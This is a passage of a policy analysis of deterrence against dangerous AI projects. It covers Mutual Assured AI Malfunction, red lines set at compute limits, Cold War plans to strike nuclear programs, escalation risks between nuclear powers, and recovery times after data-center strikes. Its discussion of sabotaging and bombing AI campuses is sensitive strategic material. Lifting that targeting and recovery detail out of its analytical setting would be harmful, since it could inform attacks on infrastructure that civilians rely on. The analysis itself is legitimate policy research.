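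If Press is right, a coalition would gain little by bombing one data center just to show that it keeps its word. The next government it threatened would ask whether the coalition could destroy that government's site and cared enough to try.

### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that Syria would cross a "red line" if it began moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. He did not specify what quantity he meant or what the United States would do. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale several times, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the rebels more support.

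On August 21 a much larger sarin attack hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. The American government put the death toll at 1,429. Ten days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. Congress never held a final vote. In September Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to surrender its chemical weapons. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tons of chemicals it had declared, but it had not given up everything. After another sarin attack in April 2017, President Donald Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

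Press's account explains fairly well why the original warning failed to prevent chemical attacks. American military power was overwhelming, but Bashar al-Assad's government was fighting for survival and the United States had much less at stake. Fearon's account fits less neatly. Critics attacked Obama for years for not following through, but polls in September 2013 found that more Americans opposed a strike than supported one, so the same audience might have punished him for carrying out the threat.

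The threat became more effective once American warships were in position and Obama had publicly decided to strike. Assad gave up most of a valuable arsenal without an attack, which is hard to explain if Syria and Russia were sure that Obama was bluffing. Press's research gives a reason to doubt the view, held by many people, that the episode proves an unenforced red line destroys a country's credibility, although a single case cannot settle the question.

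### A simple model of the decision

A government deciding whether to bomb an AI project has to weigh the danger against the cost of acting. Suppose it strikes only if

p × s × L > C

Here p is the government's estimate of the probability that the project would be catastrophic, and s is the chance that a strike would stop it. L is the loss avoided if the strike works, and C is the loss that striking would cause, including through retaliation. The units are arbitrary.

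Suppose L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 10. A government that puts the danger at 10% expects a strike to avert a loss of 5, which is less than C, so its threat is empty. If it put the danger at 50%, it would expect to avert a loss of 25 and would have reason to carry out the threat. The break-even point is 20%. Two governments with identical bombers can therefore make the same threat but differ in whether they would carry it out, depending on how great they think the danger is.

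The target can estimate s and C by counting missiles, studying air defenses and planning its own retaliation. But p is a belief held by foreign leaders, so the target can't measure it in the same way. If p is actually 50% and the target thinks it is 10%, the target will keep building and be bombed, which neither side wanted. If the target overestimates p, a bluff will succeed. The target needs to know that the striker is afraid, but it doesn't need to share that fear.

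Leaders who threaten a strike may give the target good reason to think they do not fear its AI project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers who lack concrete evidence will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would reduce the danger of preventive war, but it would also make warnings about data centers less believable. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that leaders' beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI) matter more for deterrence than how close the technology is.

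A government could show its fear by doing something only a frightened government would do, such as shutting down its own largest training runs. A government that says any superintelligence would kill everyone while building one itself is hard to believe. It could still credibly fear losing the race. For example, China might think an American superintelligence would be safe for Americans but intolerable for China, and keep building its own.

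The other terms matter too. If the target disperses its chips until s falls to 0.15, the striker must believe the probability of catastrophe is above 67% to justify a strike. If expected retaliation raises C to 60, even a government certain of catastrophe would not strike, because a strike would save at most 50. A leading state could also try to reduce L. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make preventive war less likely by convincing rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to trample them. That would not reassure a rival worried about an accident.

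Retaliation usually makes striking first less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike as

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where I is the initial cost, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond, and D is the damage if that fails. With I at 10, D at 100 and π at 0.5, the prize must be worth at least 120. If D rises to 1,000, the figure becomes 1,020. Waiting is tolerable in that standoff because each side survives as long as nobody attacks.

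In a race to AGI, by contrast, the paper assumes that the loser cannot retaliate against a winner that controls its own system, and that both are ruined if the winner loses control, so neither side can count on being safe if it waits. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to restore deterrence by threatening the project before it is finished.

### What MAIM would need to work

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence:

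1. A rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

American policy on Taiwan meets the first three fairly well, because a large-scale Chinese invasion would be unmistakable. MIRI considers the lack of a similarly clear line to be MAIM's main weakness.

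#### Seeing what a rival is building

Satellites can find a data center but cannot show how good its models are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and buildings may be poor measures of progress, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said the model surprised them.

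Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might fail to notice a new kind of model and do nothing. Each government might also strike first because it feared that the other was about to attack by mistake. More spying would help only up to a point, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its research too.

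*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes threatening sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs to see violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them, but the inspections that reveal violations would begin only after the threat had worked. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, but that would look much more like blackmail.

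#### Finding a threshold

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a red line. They would draw it at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. They argue that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to intervene.

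MIRI thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. Automation of AI research is also gradual. If AI does 60% of a company's research this year, 75% next year and 88% the year after, no single step obviously justifies an attack. Strategists call advancing in such small steps "salami slicing", because someone can take a whole sausage in slices too thin to fight over. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this gradual progress with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable.

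#### Capability and will

Even a government that saw the danger clearly might be unable to stop it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the American research organization RAND, was an early critique of MAIM. Mazarr restates its main point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to any plan to halt a superpower's whole AI industry, but a weaker one to a plan to stop a single training run, which might require hitting only a few campuses.

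War games offer some support for the skeptics. MIRI describes exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. The sample is small, and the players did not face real attacks.

The attacker might also back down, because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, a state can deter a strike on its data centers by threatening to retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons. The United States and China also distrust each other so much that the United States might mistake a sincere Chinese warning for a bluff. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, though on Press's theory this history should matter less than what China stands to lose.

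Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds, so they think it requires neither retaliation nor knowing who was responsible. They are right that a developer who expects sabotage may give up without knowing which country will carry it out. But this answers only part of the objection, because a country considering sabotage still has to decide whether to risk retaliation.

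A government could show more resolve by escalating gradually, for example by disrupting a training run and then damaging a cooling system, than by only making speeches. The target would also learn where its own defenses are weak.

#### Would losing the project be punishment enough?

Deterrence theorists distinguish between denial, the threat to make an action fail, and punishment, the threat to make it painful even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial. Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as it would if a rival wrecked it. A threatened state may therefore reason that it has nothing to lose by continuing.

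The two losses differ slightly, because a government that stops before building a site like Stargate Abilene keeps the money. But that money matters little compared with the prospect of dominating the world or escaping domination. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten broader punishment, which would make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival keeps going. Threats tied to the riskiest methods might push the rival toward safer ones, and protecting its data centers would take money from research. If it also rejected inspections and ignored milder attacks, other states would have good evidence of its intentions. This is a sensible defense, but a much weaker claim than the original paper's, which is that no state would dare to grab for dominance.

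They also say that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing to superintelligence, which would tempt rivals to attack even if no one had named the arrangement. That is fair, and it explains why critics have trouble dismissing MAIM. But a temptation to attack is different from stable deterrence. Rehman and colleagues feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

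Delaney has tried to quantify the dispute, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he puts the chance that China will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack at 60%, and the chance that the United States will then back down at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three will happen. The figures are personal guesses, but they show how a plausible argument with three uncertain steps can have an unlikely conclusion.

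Some RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress while dispersing and protecting their own systems. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want a more resilient American AI industry, partly to avoid disruptions to its progress. In the strike model, both proposals reduce s. They could prevent a war between rivals, but they would make it harder for anyone to stop a project that was about to cause a catastrophe.

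### Drawing the line at a compute limit

A limit on computing power, such as the 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, is easier to state than a limit on capability. MIRI prefers limits that apply early, at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, because they are easier to monitor and leave more time to respond.

Checking compliance with AI limits would still leave some doubt. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares the problem to the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Tamper-evident records from AI chips could reduce the uncertainty, but more intrusive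 checks might reveal commercial and military secrets.

If the line is precise, a rival also knows exactly how far it can go. Mueller warns that an opponent may safely move close to an explicit red line, whereas a vaguer threat would have kept it further away. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then call further training of the same model a new run, so the rule would have to add the runs together.

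A cautious limit makes the threat of an immediate strike hard to believe. Suppose only 2% of runs just above 10^24 FLOP would lead to catastrophe. In the strike model, bombing one would avoid an expected loss of 1 but cause a loss of 10. Everyone can do this calculation, so nobody would believe that the coalition would bomb a site merely for exceeding the limit. If the limit were much higher, runs just above it would be more dangerous and the threat more believable, but the coalition might have too little time to act.

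A coalition could make its threat to strike more believable by answering a first violation with a demand for inspection. Suppose developers of catastrophic projects refuse inspection 90% of the time and developers of harmless ones 10% of the time. One refusal would raise the estimated probability that a project is catastrophic from 2% to about 16%, still below the break-even point of 20%. If a second refusal, under sanctions, were equally informative, it would raise the estimate to about 62%, and the threat would become credible. Real refusals would be weaker evidence, since governments with nothing dangerous to hide also guard their secrets.

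Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. No published rule states exactly when a NATO country will shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

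These examples show that ambiguity can work when the forbidden act is recognizably hostile. Training a model, by contrast, is ordinary business, and a company that does not know the limit may exceed it without noticing. Obama's vague warning to Syria also left unclear whether it covered small chemical attacks. A coalition should probably be exact about the limit and vague about the response. A developer would then know that 2 × 10^24 FLOP was forbidden, but not whether exceeding the limit would bring sanctions, sabotage or, after further refusals, missile strikes.

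### A coalition that agrees on the danger

Supporters of a worldwide ban expect it would seldom lead to bombing. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that leaders who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, for the same reason they do not want to start a nuclear war. It suggests that if the leaders of six major powers, including China, Russia and the United States, sincerely believed that their survival depended on the ban, even a leader who disagreed "probably wouldn’t want to try their luck" against them.

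The strike model supports this if the coalition is united. Its members would have shown their fear by giving up their own projects, so an outsider would have little reason to doubt their estimate of p. They could cut off chips and expertise, which would make rebuilding harder and raise s. The outsider would have no great power to defend it, which would lower C. On Press's account, such a threat would be highly credible because the coalition would have the power to act and an obvious interest in doing so.

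Getting leaders to agree on the danger is the difficult part. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions. It also cites polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A Chinese official who read the poll could reasonably ask why American companies were still trying to build superintelligence, and an American official could ask the same about Alibaba.

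The argument also works much better for a small holdout than for a large one. If China or the United States left the coalition, the remaining members would lose much of their leverage over chips and would have to include possible nuclear retaliation in C. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that force might then be necessary and that the holdout might choose to escalate.

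## Strikes on nuclear-armed states and the risk of escalation

Most of the largest AI projects are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when they were attacked, so those cases are a poor guide to how a nuclear power would respond. Closer comparisons come from the Cold War, though none of the attacks considered then took place. American officials considered attacking the Soviet Union and later China to keep them from becoming dangerous nuclear powers, and in 1969 Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China.

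### The Soviet Union, 1945–1954

Only the United States had nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to Gentile, a military historian, the idea of striking an enemy before it could launch an air attack on the United States became widespread after 1945. American leaders often hinted at it rather than stating it openly, because attacking first went against a powerful national ideal.

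The debate became public in 1950, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested that the United States consider "a war of aggression for peace" and the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for offering to carry out an attack if ordered. Time's *Background For War* reports that President Harry Truman then muffled official talk of the subject, though the public kept discussing it.

*NSC 68*, a secret policy paper written for Truman that year, summarizes the case for war. Its supporters argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and avoided open combat only because that suited it. Some added that democracies would never mobilize enough to stop Soviet expansion unless they were fighting. *NSC 68* called this a powerful argument but rejected it because the United States could attack only with atomic weapons, which would probably not force a surrender, and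 Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans and allies would also doubt that a surprise attack was just. The paper made an exception for countering a Soviet attack that was on its way or about to be launched, which is close to the usual legal test of imminence.

President Dwight Eisenhower raised the question of preventive war again in a private memo in 1953. But in August 1954 he publicly dismissed the idea as ridiculous and unthinkable, according to the news report *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War*.

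The Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, and it came close to nuclear war with the United States over Cuba in 1962. Advocates of an early attack were right that the danger would grow, but the war they thought was better fought early never happened.

### American plans against China, 1961–1964

President John F. Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test would be the worst event of the 1960s. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents to show that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, seriously explored ways to prevent the test. Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities.

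Early in 1963 Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States could coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban. Their options ranged from sabotage and blockades to conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic", partly because China was likely to retaliate. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether an air strike escalated the conflict or made China give in quickly.

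Kennedy therefore approached Moscow. In May 1963 Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who refused to discuss it. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and predicted that having the bomb would make China "more restrained". He could not easily discuss attacking another communist state, even one he was quarreling with.

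Taiwan was more willing. That September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed using American transport for commando raids on China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could get that far inland without China shooting them down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

#### Robert Johnson's objections

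Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful case against a strike. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same. In April 1964 he examined the possible attacks and warned that American planners might not know where all the targets were. A successful attack would delay the Chinese program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Since the sites were deep inside China, destroying them would take large bomber raids that Beijing or Moscow could mistake for the start of a much bigger war.

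Robert Johnson thought other countries might accept a strike if China was openly flouting worldwide arms control agreements. Supporters of an AI treaty backed by force rely on a similar idea. But Johnson expected such agreements only after China had tested a bomb, and he thought the Soviet Union was highly unlikely to go along with an attack.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test a nuclear weapon rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the options of striking during a war with China and asking Moscow for help again. Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin again declined to help, and China exploded its first bomb on October 16.

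#### After the Chinese test

The test showed how poor American intelligence had been. The CIA had expected a plutonium bomb and believed the reactor that would supply it was at Baotou. The Chinese bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which had been producing it since January. Robert Johnson had been told that China might never complete that plant. By 1964 a raid on Baotou alone would probably not have prevented the test. A state attacking an AI project could also rely on bad intelligence and strike the wrong campus.

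China promised on the day of its first nuclear test never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not set out to conquer its neighbors. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, but restraint gave up a chance to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. George Rathjens, an American arms control official, complained in 1964 that Robert Johnson had given this possible benefit of a strike too little weight. India, the country American officials worried about most, tested a nuclear device ten years later.

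### Soviet soundings about China, 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) describes how the Soviet government then alternated offers of talks with hints that it might destroy China's nuclear sites. In April two Soviet officials, one of them Premier Alexei Kosygin's son-in-law, said in Boston that the Soviet Union would eventually have to eliminate China's arsenal, even if that meant using nuclear weapons.

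On August 18 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer posing as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked those sites. The State Department put the chance of a strike at less than even, reasoning that the Soviets could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, that China could rebuild, and that the raid might start a long war. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". It is still unclear whether Davydov was testing reactions to a real plan or trying to frighten China, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), which reproduces the American record of the conversation.

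China already had nuclear weapons, but the CIA estimated it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles, and a first strike could have destroyed them. Chinese leaders therefore threatened a vast ground war. Premier Zhou Enlai warned that such a war would "know no boundaries", and in October the government announced that a raid on its strategic sites "will be war". Gerson finds that Soviet leaders worried more about an invasion by millions of Chinese soldiers than about China's few missiles.

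China dismissed the Soviet threats until late August, when the CIA's director told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about a strike. Gerson argues that these inquiries made the threat believable and led China to negotiate. But the talks were about the border, and China kept its nuclear program. It carried out its first underground test on September 22, in the middle of the crisis, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

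The threats also frightened Chinese leaders, probably more than Moscow intended. The leaders suspected that the border talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Mao Zedong and others left Beijing, and on October 18 China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The confrontation helped push China toward the United States, according to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*.

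If a coalition quietly consulted its allies about bombing a data center and the discussions leaked, the leak might likewise be more convincing than any public warning. It might also lead the target to put its missiles on alert.

### When governments consider attacking

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred governments. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively, and some were willing to accept severe consequences.

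This finding fits Kennedy, who was more alarmed than Johnson and more interested in a strike. But it seems to conflict with the archives, where retaliation appears repeatedly as a reason for caution. One explanation is that Fuhrmann and Kreps group attacks that governments carried out with attacks they only considered. The prospect of retaliation may deter leaders from carrying out a strike even if it doesn't deter them from ordering plans for one. Their study also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show how much an existing arsenal deters an attacker.

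Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's data centers in October 2026, which is some direct evidence that a nuclear power will not necessarily answer an attack on its AI hardware with a nuclear strike. But Russia and Ukraine had been at war for years, and Russia had little reason to see the drones as the start of something larger. A first strike between the United States and China would lack that context.

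### How a raid could become a war

#### Retaliation in kind

The most obvious response to a strike on a data center is to strike one of the attacker's data centers. Ukraine explained its strikes on Yandex as this kind of retaliation. Leaders might consider such a response measured, but many data centers also serve banks and hospitals, so each round could harm more civilians and increase the pressure to retaliate again. A country racing to build powerful AI would have more to lose from these strikes than one that had already shut down its largest training runs.

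#### Mistaking a limited strike for a larger one

Robert Johnson's worry about bombers deep in China applies equally to strikes on AI campuses. To reach them, an attacker might first have to destroy radars and air defenses, which is also how a major war would begin. Radar cannot show whether an incoming missile has a conventional or a nuclear warhead, or whether more will follow. The attacker could call to say that the raid was limited, but the victim would have little reason to believe it. CNAS reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping told their officials in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI, which might help if it existed before a crisis.

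#### Damage to military command systems

If a country's armed forces run communications or intelligence systems in a civilian data center, an attack on the AI hardware there could accidentally disable those systems. This is unlikely to cut leaders off from their nuclear arsenal, because governments generally keep the systems that control nuclear weapons separate from commercial ones. But commanders who saw parts of their network fail during an air raid might conclude that the attacker was trying to blind them before a bigger attack, when the attacker may not have known that the building held military systems.

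#### Pressure to use weapons before losing them

A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to fire them first, or to put them on such high alert that a false alarm could lead to their launch. This pressure is greatest on a country with few weapons, such as China in 1969.

AI could increase the risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI may make it easier to find missiles and submarines, and that even the belief that a rival could do so would weaken deterrence. AI may also speed up military decisions, leaving less time for a hotline call. A government behind in AI might then see a raid on its data centers as the first step in disarming it, especially if the attacker kept its own AI program running.

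### Strikes between the United States and China

American aircraft attacking a campus in China could fly from bases in Japan or Guam, and China could retaliate against those bases without attacking the American mainland. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first makes a nuclear response to a small conventional raid unlikely. The danger would increase in the fighting that followed, because some Chinese missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. If the United States tried to destroy the missiles threatening Guam, it might hit part of China's nuclear force.

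A Chinese missile strike on the United States would be more dangerous from the start. China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland, and most of its intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads. American officers who detected a launch would have about half an hour to decide what it was, and the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. China would therefore have good reason to prefer sabotage, or drones that its agents launch near the target.

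The risk of escalation grows with the size of the operation. Destroying one campus might take a few missiles, but Rehman and colleagues warned that hitting hundreds of AI targets might require nuclear weapons. An attack meant to end a rival's AI industry, rather than interrupt one training run, would be very hard to distinguish from general war.

### A company's data center in a third country

Suppose an American company trains a forbidden model in a Gulf state, and China bombs the site. The host has no nuclear weapons, and losing the site would not threaten America's nuclear forces, so the risk of escalation depends mainly on whether the United States treats the raid as an attack on itself. It would be under much more pressure to do so if American engineers died, if it had troops nearby, or if the host were a treaty ally such as Japan.

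Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Emirates fit this description. But the United States was already at war with Iran, so these attacks do not show whether a similar raid would start a war.

A strike would be much less risky, and the threat of one more credible, if neither the company nor its host country had powerful allies. Companies that wanted to evade an AI limit would therefore have a reason to build in countries that a nuclear power protects, and an enforcement regime that struck only unprotected countries would soon look unfair.

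### If sabotage stops working

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies made their projects very hard to hack, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone. This is not an immediate problem. The paper puts AI companies in 2025 at about level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the most capable state attackers. It expects them to find level four or five very hard to reach.

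Better security protects AI models from criminals and from governments that would misuse them. But if it also stopped a government from quietly disrupting a rival's training run, that government would have to choose sooner between tolerating the run and bombing it.

Governments could still cut off a project's supply of chips, recruit insiders or damage its power lines, so the claim that only missiles would remain is somewhat overstated. Inspections would be a better substitute, because a government that can see what its rival is training has less need to break in. Companies could then improve their security without leaving war as the only check on their work.

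### Is some nuclear risk worth running?

In his 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky argued that a coalition should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. Even a terrible nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whereas he expects superintelligence to leave none. Governments have also risked nuclear war over threats smaller than human extinction. Kennedy did so in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and NATO has relied for decades on a policy that could end in nuclear war.

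Critics reply that a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data center is either reckless or empty. Leaders willing to carry it out might start the catastrophe they fear, but if the prospect of retaliation would stop them, the target can ignore the threat.

Schelling offered a partial way out of this dilemma. Few people would believe a leader who threatened to start a nuclear war on purpose, but a leader can more plausibly threaten to begin a confrontation that might get out of control. The target has to take that threat seriously even if neither side wants a war. However, the threat works only because the risk is real, so the charge of recklessness still applies.

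The Cold War cases are the best evidence for critics of strikes. Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China intolerable, but the United States accepted one and was on much better terms with it within a decade. Supporters of strikes can answer that Mao could be deterred and a superintelligence might not be. That is a good reply if the fear is that developers will lose control of their AI, but it does not help a government that mainly fears a rival will become too powerful, because American officials had the same fear in 1950 and 1963.

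The risk of escalation also accumulates with repeated strikes. If each strike on a nuclear power had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, ten strikes would have about an 18% chance of doing so. Leaving AI projects alone accumulates risk in the same way, since ten training runs that each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe would have the same chance of causing at least one. A government that accepts nuclear risk to stop one project should therefore expect to face the decision again, and should compare the danger of a long campaign of strikes with the danger of the projects it would prevent.

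## How fast an AI program could rebuild after a strike

How often a coalition would have to bomb an AI project depends on how quickly the project recovers. Bombs can destroy its chips, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. They are much less likely to destroy the trained model, because its owners can keep copies of its "weights" (the numbers that make it up) elsewhere. The algorithms, the chips at other sites and most of the staff would usually survive too. Suppliers would still deliver earlier orders unless somebody stopped them.

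The table gives rough recovery times for a well-funded project that can buy whatever it needs.

| Part of the program | Time to replace it or resume using it |
|---|---|
| Weights, code and saved training progress | Hours, if a copy exists elsewhere |
| Chips at other sites | Days or weeks, to switch them from other work |
| Destroyed chips | Three months to a year |
| Building | About four months for a converted factory, one to three years for a new campus |
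| Large power transformers | Two to three years |

The three-month figure for chips is based on Epoch AI's assumption that chips go into use about a quarter of a year after they are sold. The four-month figure comes from Colossus 1, which xAI set up in 2024 by filling an old factory with chips and bringing in mobile gas turbines. Transformers take the longest to replace, so an attacker that hit only a campus's substation might idle the site for a long time and kill very few people. But the owner could truck the chips to a site that still had power.

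Soot from a fire can ruin chips that the flames never reach. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) explains that Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which can carry in soot. Soot conducts electricity, so it can short-circuit the closely spaced contacts on a circuit board. Four specialists were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. According to the article, cleaning the machines could take months, and replacing their Nvidia chips could take years.

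### How the data centers hit in 2026 recovered

Amazon's sites in the Gulf have recovered slowly from the Iranian drone strikes. Water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that in mid-September Amazon gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati "availability zones", groups of data centers kept separate so that one failure does not stop them all. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain affected several zones at once, more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand.

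Six months after the strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening. The company had the money, having committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, but it had little reason to hurry back to a region where more attacks were likely. A determined government could therefore probably rebuild faster. Most of Amazon's customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

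Yandex could not move its users' data abroad, because Russian law requires companies to keep it in Russia. Even so, the Russian business daily Vedomosti (2026) reported that the company had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, and access to 99.99% of the files on its storage service by December 2.

Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex could not recover 2.84% of the customer data in its cloud, perhaps 100,000 terabytes. The strikes had wrecked the equipment, and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

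Developers routinely save copies of a model during training. An AI project that expected an attack could keep those copies at another site, so a strike would erase only the hours or days of training since the last copy.

Early reports probably overstated the damage to Yandex's AI hardware. On October 16 the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Russia could not easily replace the Nvidia A100 chips in the company's three supercomputers. Ten days later Yandex said the machines were undamaged and had been moved, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex has a reason to play down its losses, and it was still installing the machines at their new sites. If its account is accurate, the drones closed the buildings without destroying the most valuable equipment inside.

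Yandex still had to replace other hardware. Industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that this could take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). The worldwide AI boom makes replacement harder. Oleksandr Hlushchenko, a technology consultant quoted by the Ukrainian site Internetua (2026), said that graphics cards had become three to five times as expensive within a year, and that companies such as Google and OpenAI reserve large quantities of equipment in advance. A project under sanctions would have to compete with these companies for hardware through middlemen.

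### A simple model of the delay

Suppose a project loses most of its chips and cannot get any more. Better algorithms will gradually let the surviving chips do what the whole cluster could have done before. If a share r of the chips survives, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor a each year, the delay in years is

T = ln(1/r) / ln(a)

If the yearly fall is threefold, as Scher and colleagues assume, a strike that destroys 80% of the chips delays the program by ln 5 / ln 3 years, or about 18 months. The next table shows the delay in months under other assumptions.

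| Yearly fall in compute needed | 50% of chips destroyed | 80% destroyed | 95% destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 21 | 48 | 89 |
| Twofold | 12 | 28 | 52 |
| Threefold | 8 | 18 | 33 |
| Tenfold | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The threefold estimate describes past progress, and the future rate could be very different. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems may take over AI research. A project whose models did its research might progress much faster, if it still had enough chips to run them. But losing chips would also slow its research, because developers need chips to test new ideas. The project could still copy methods that other developers published.

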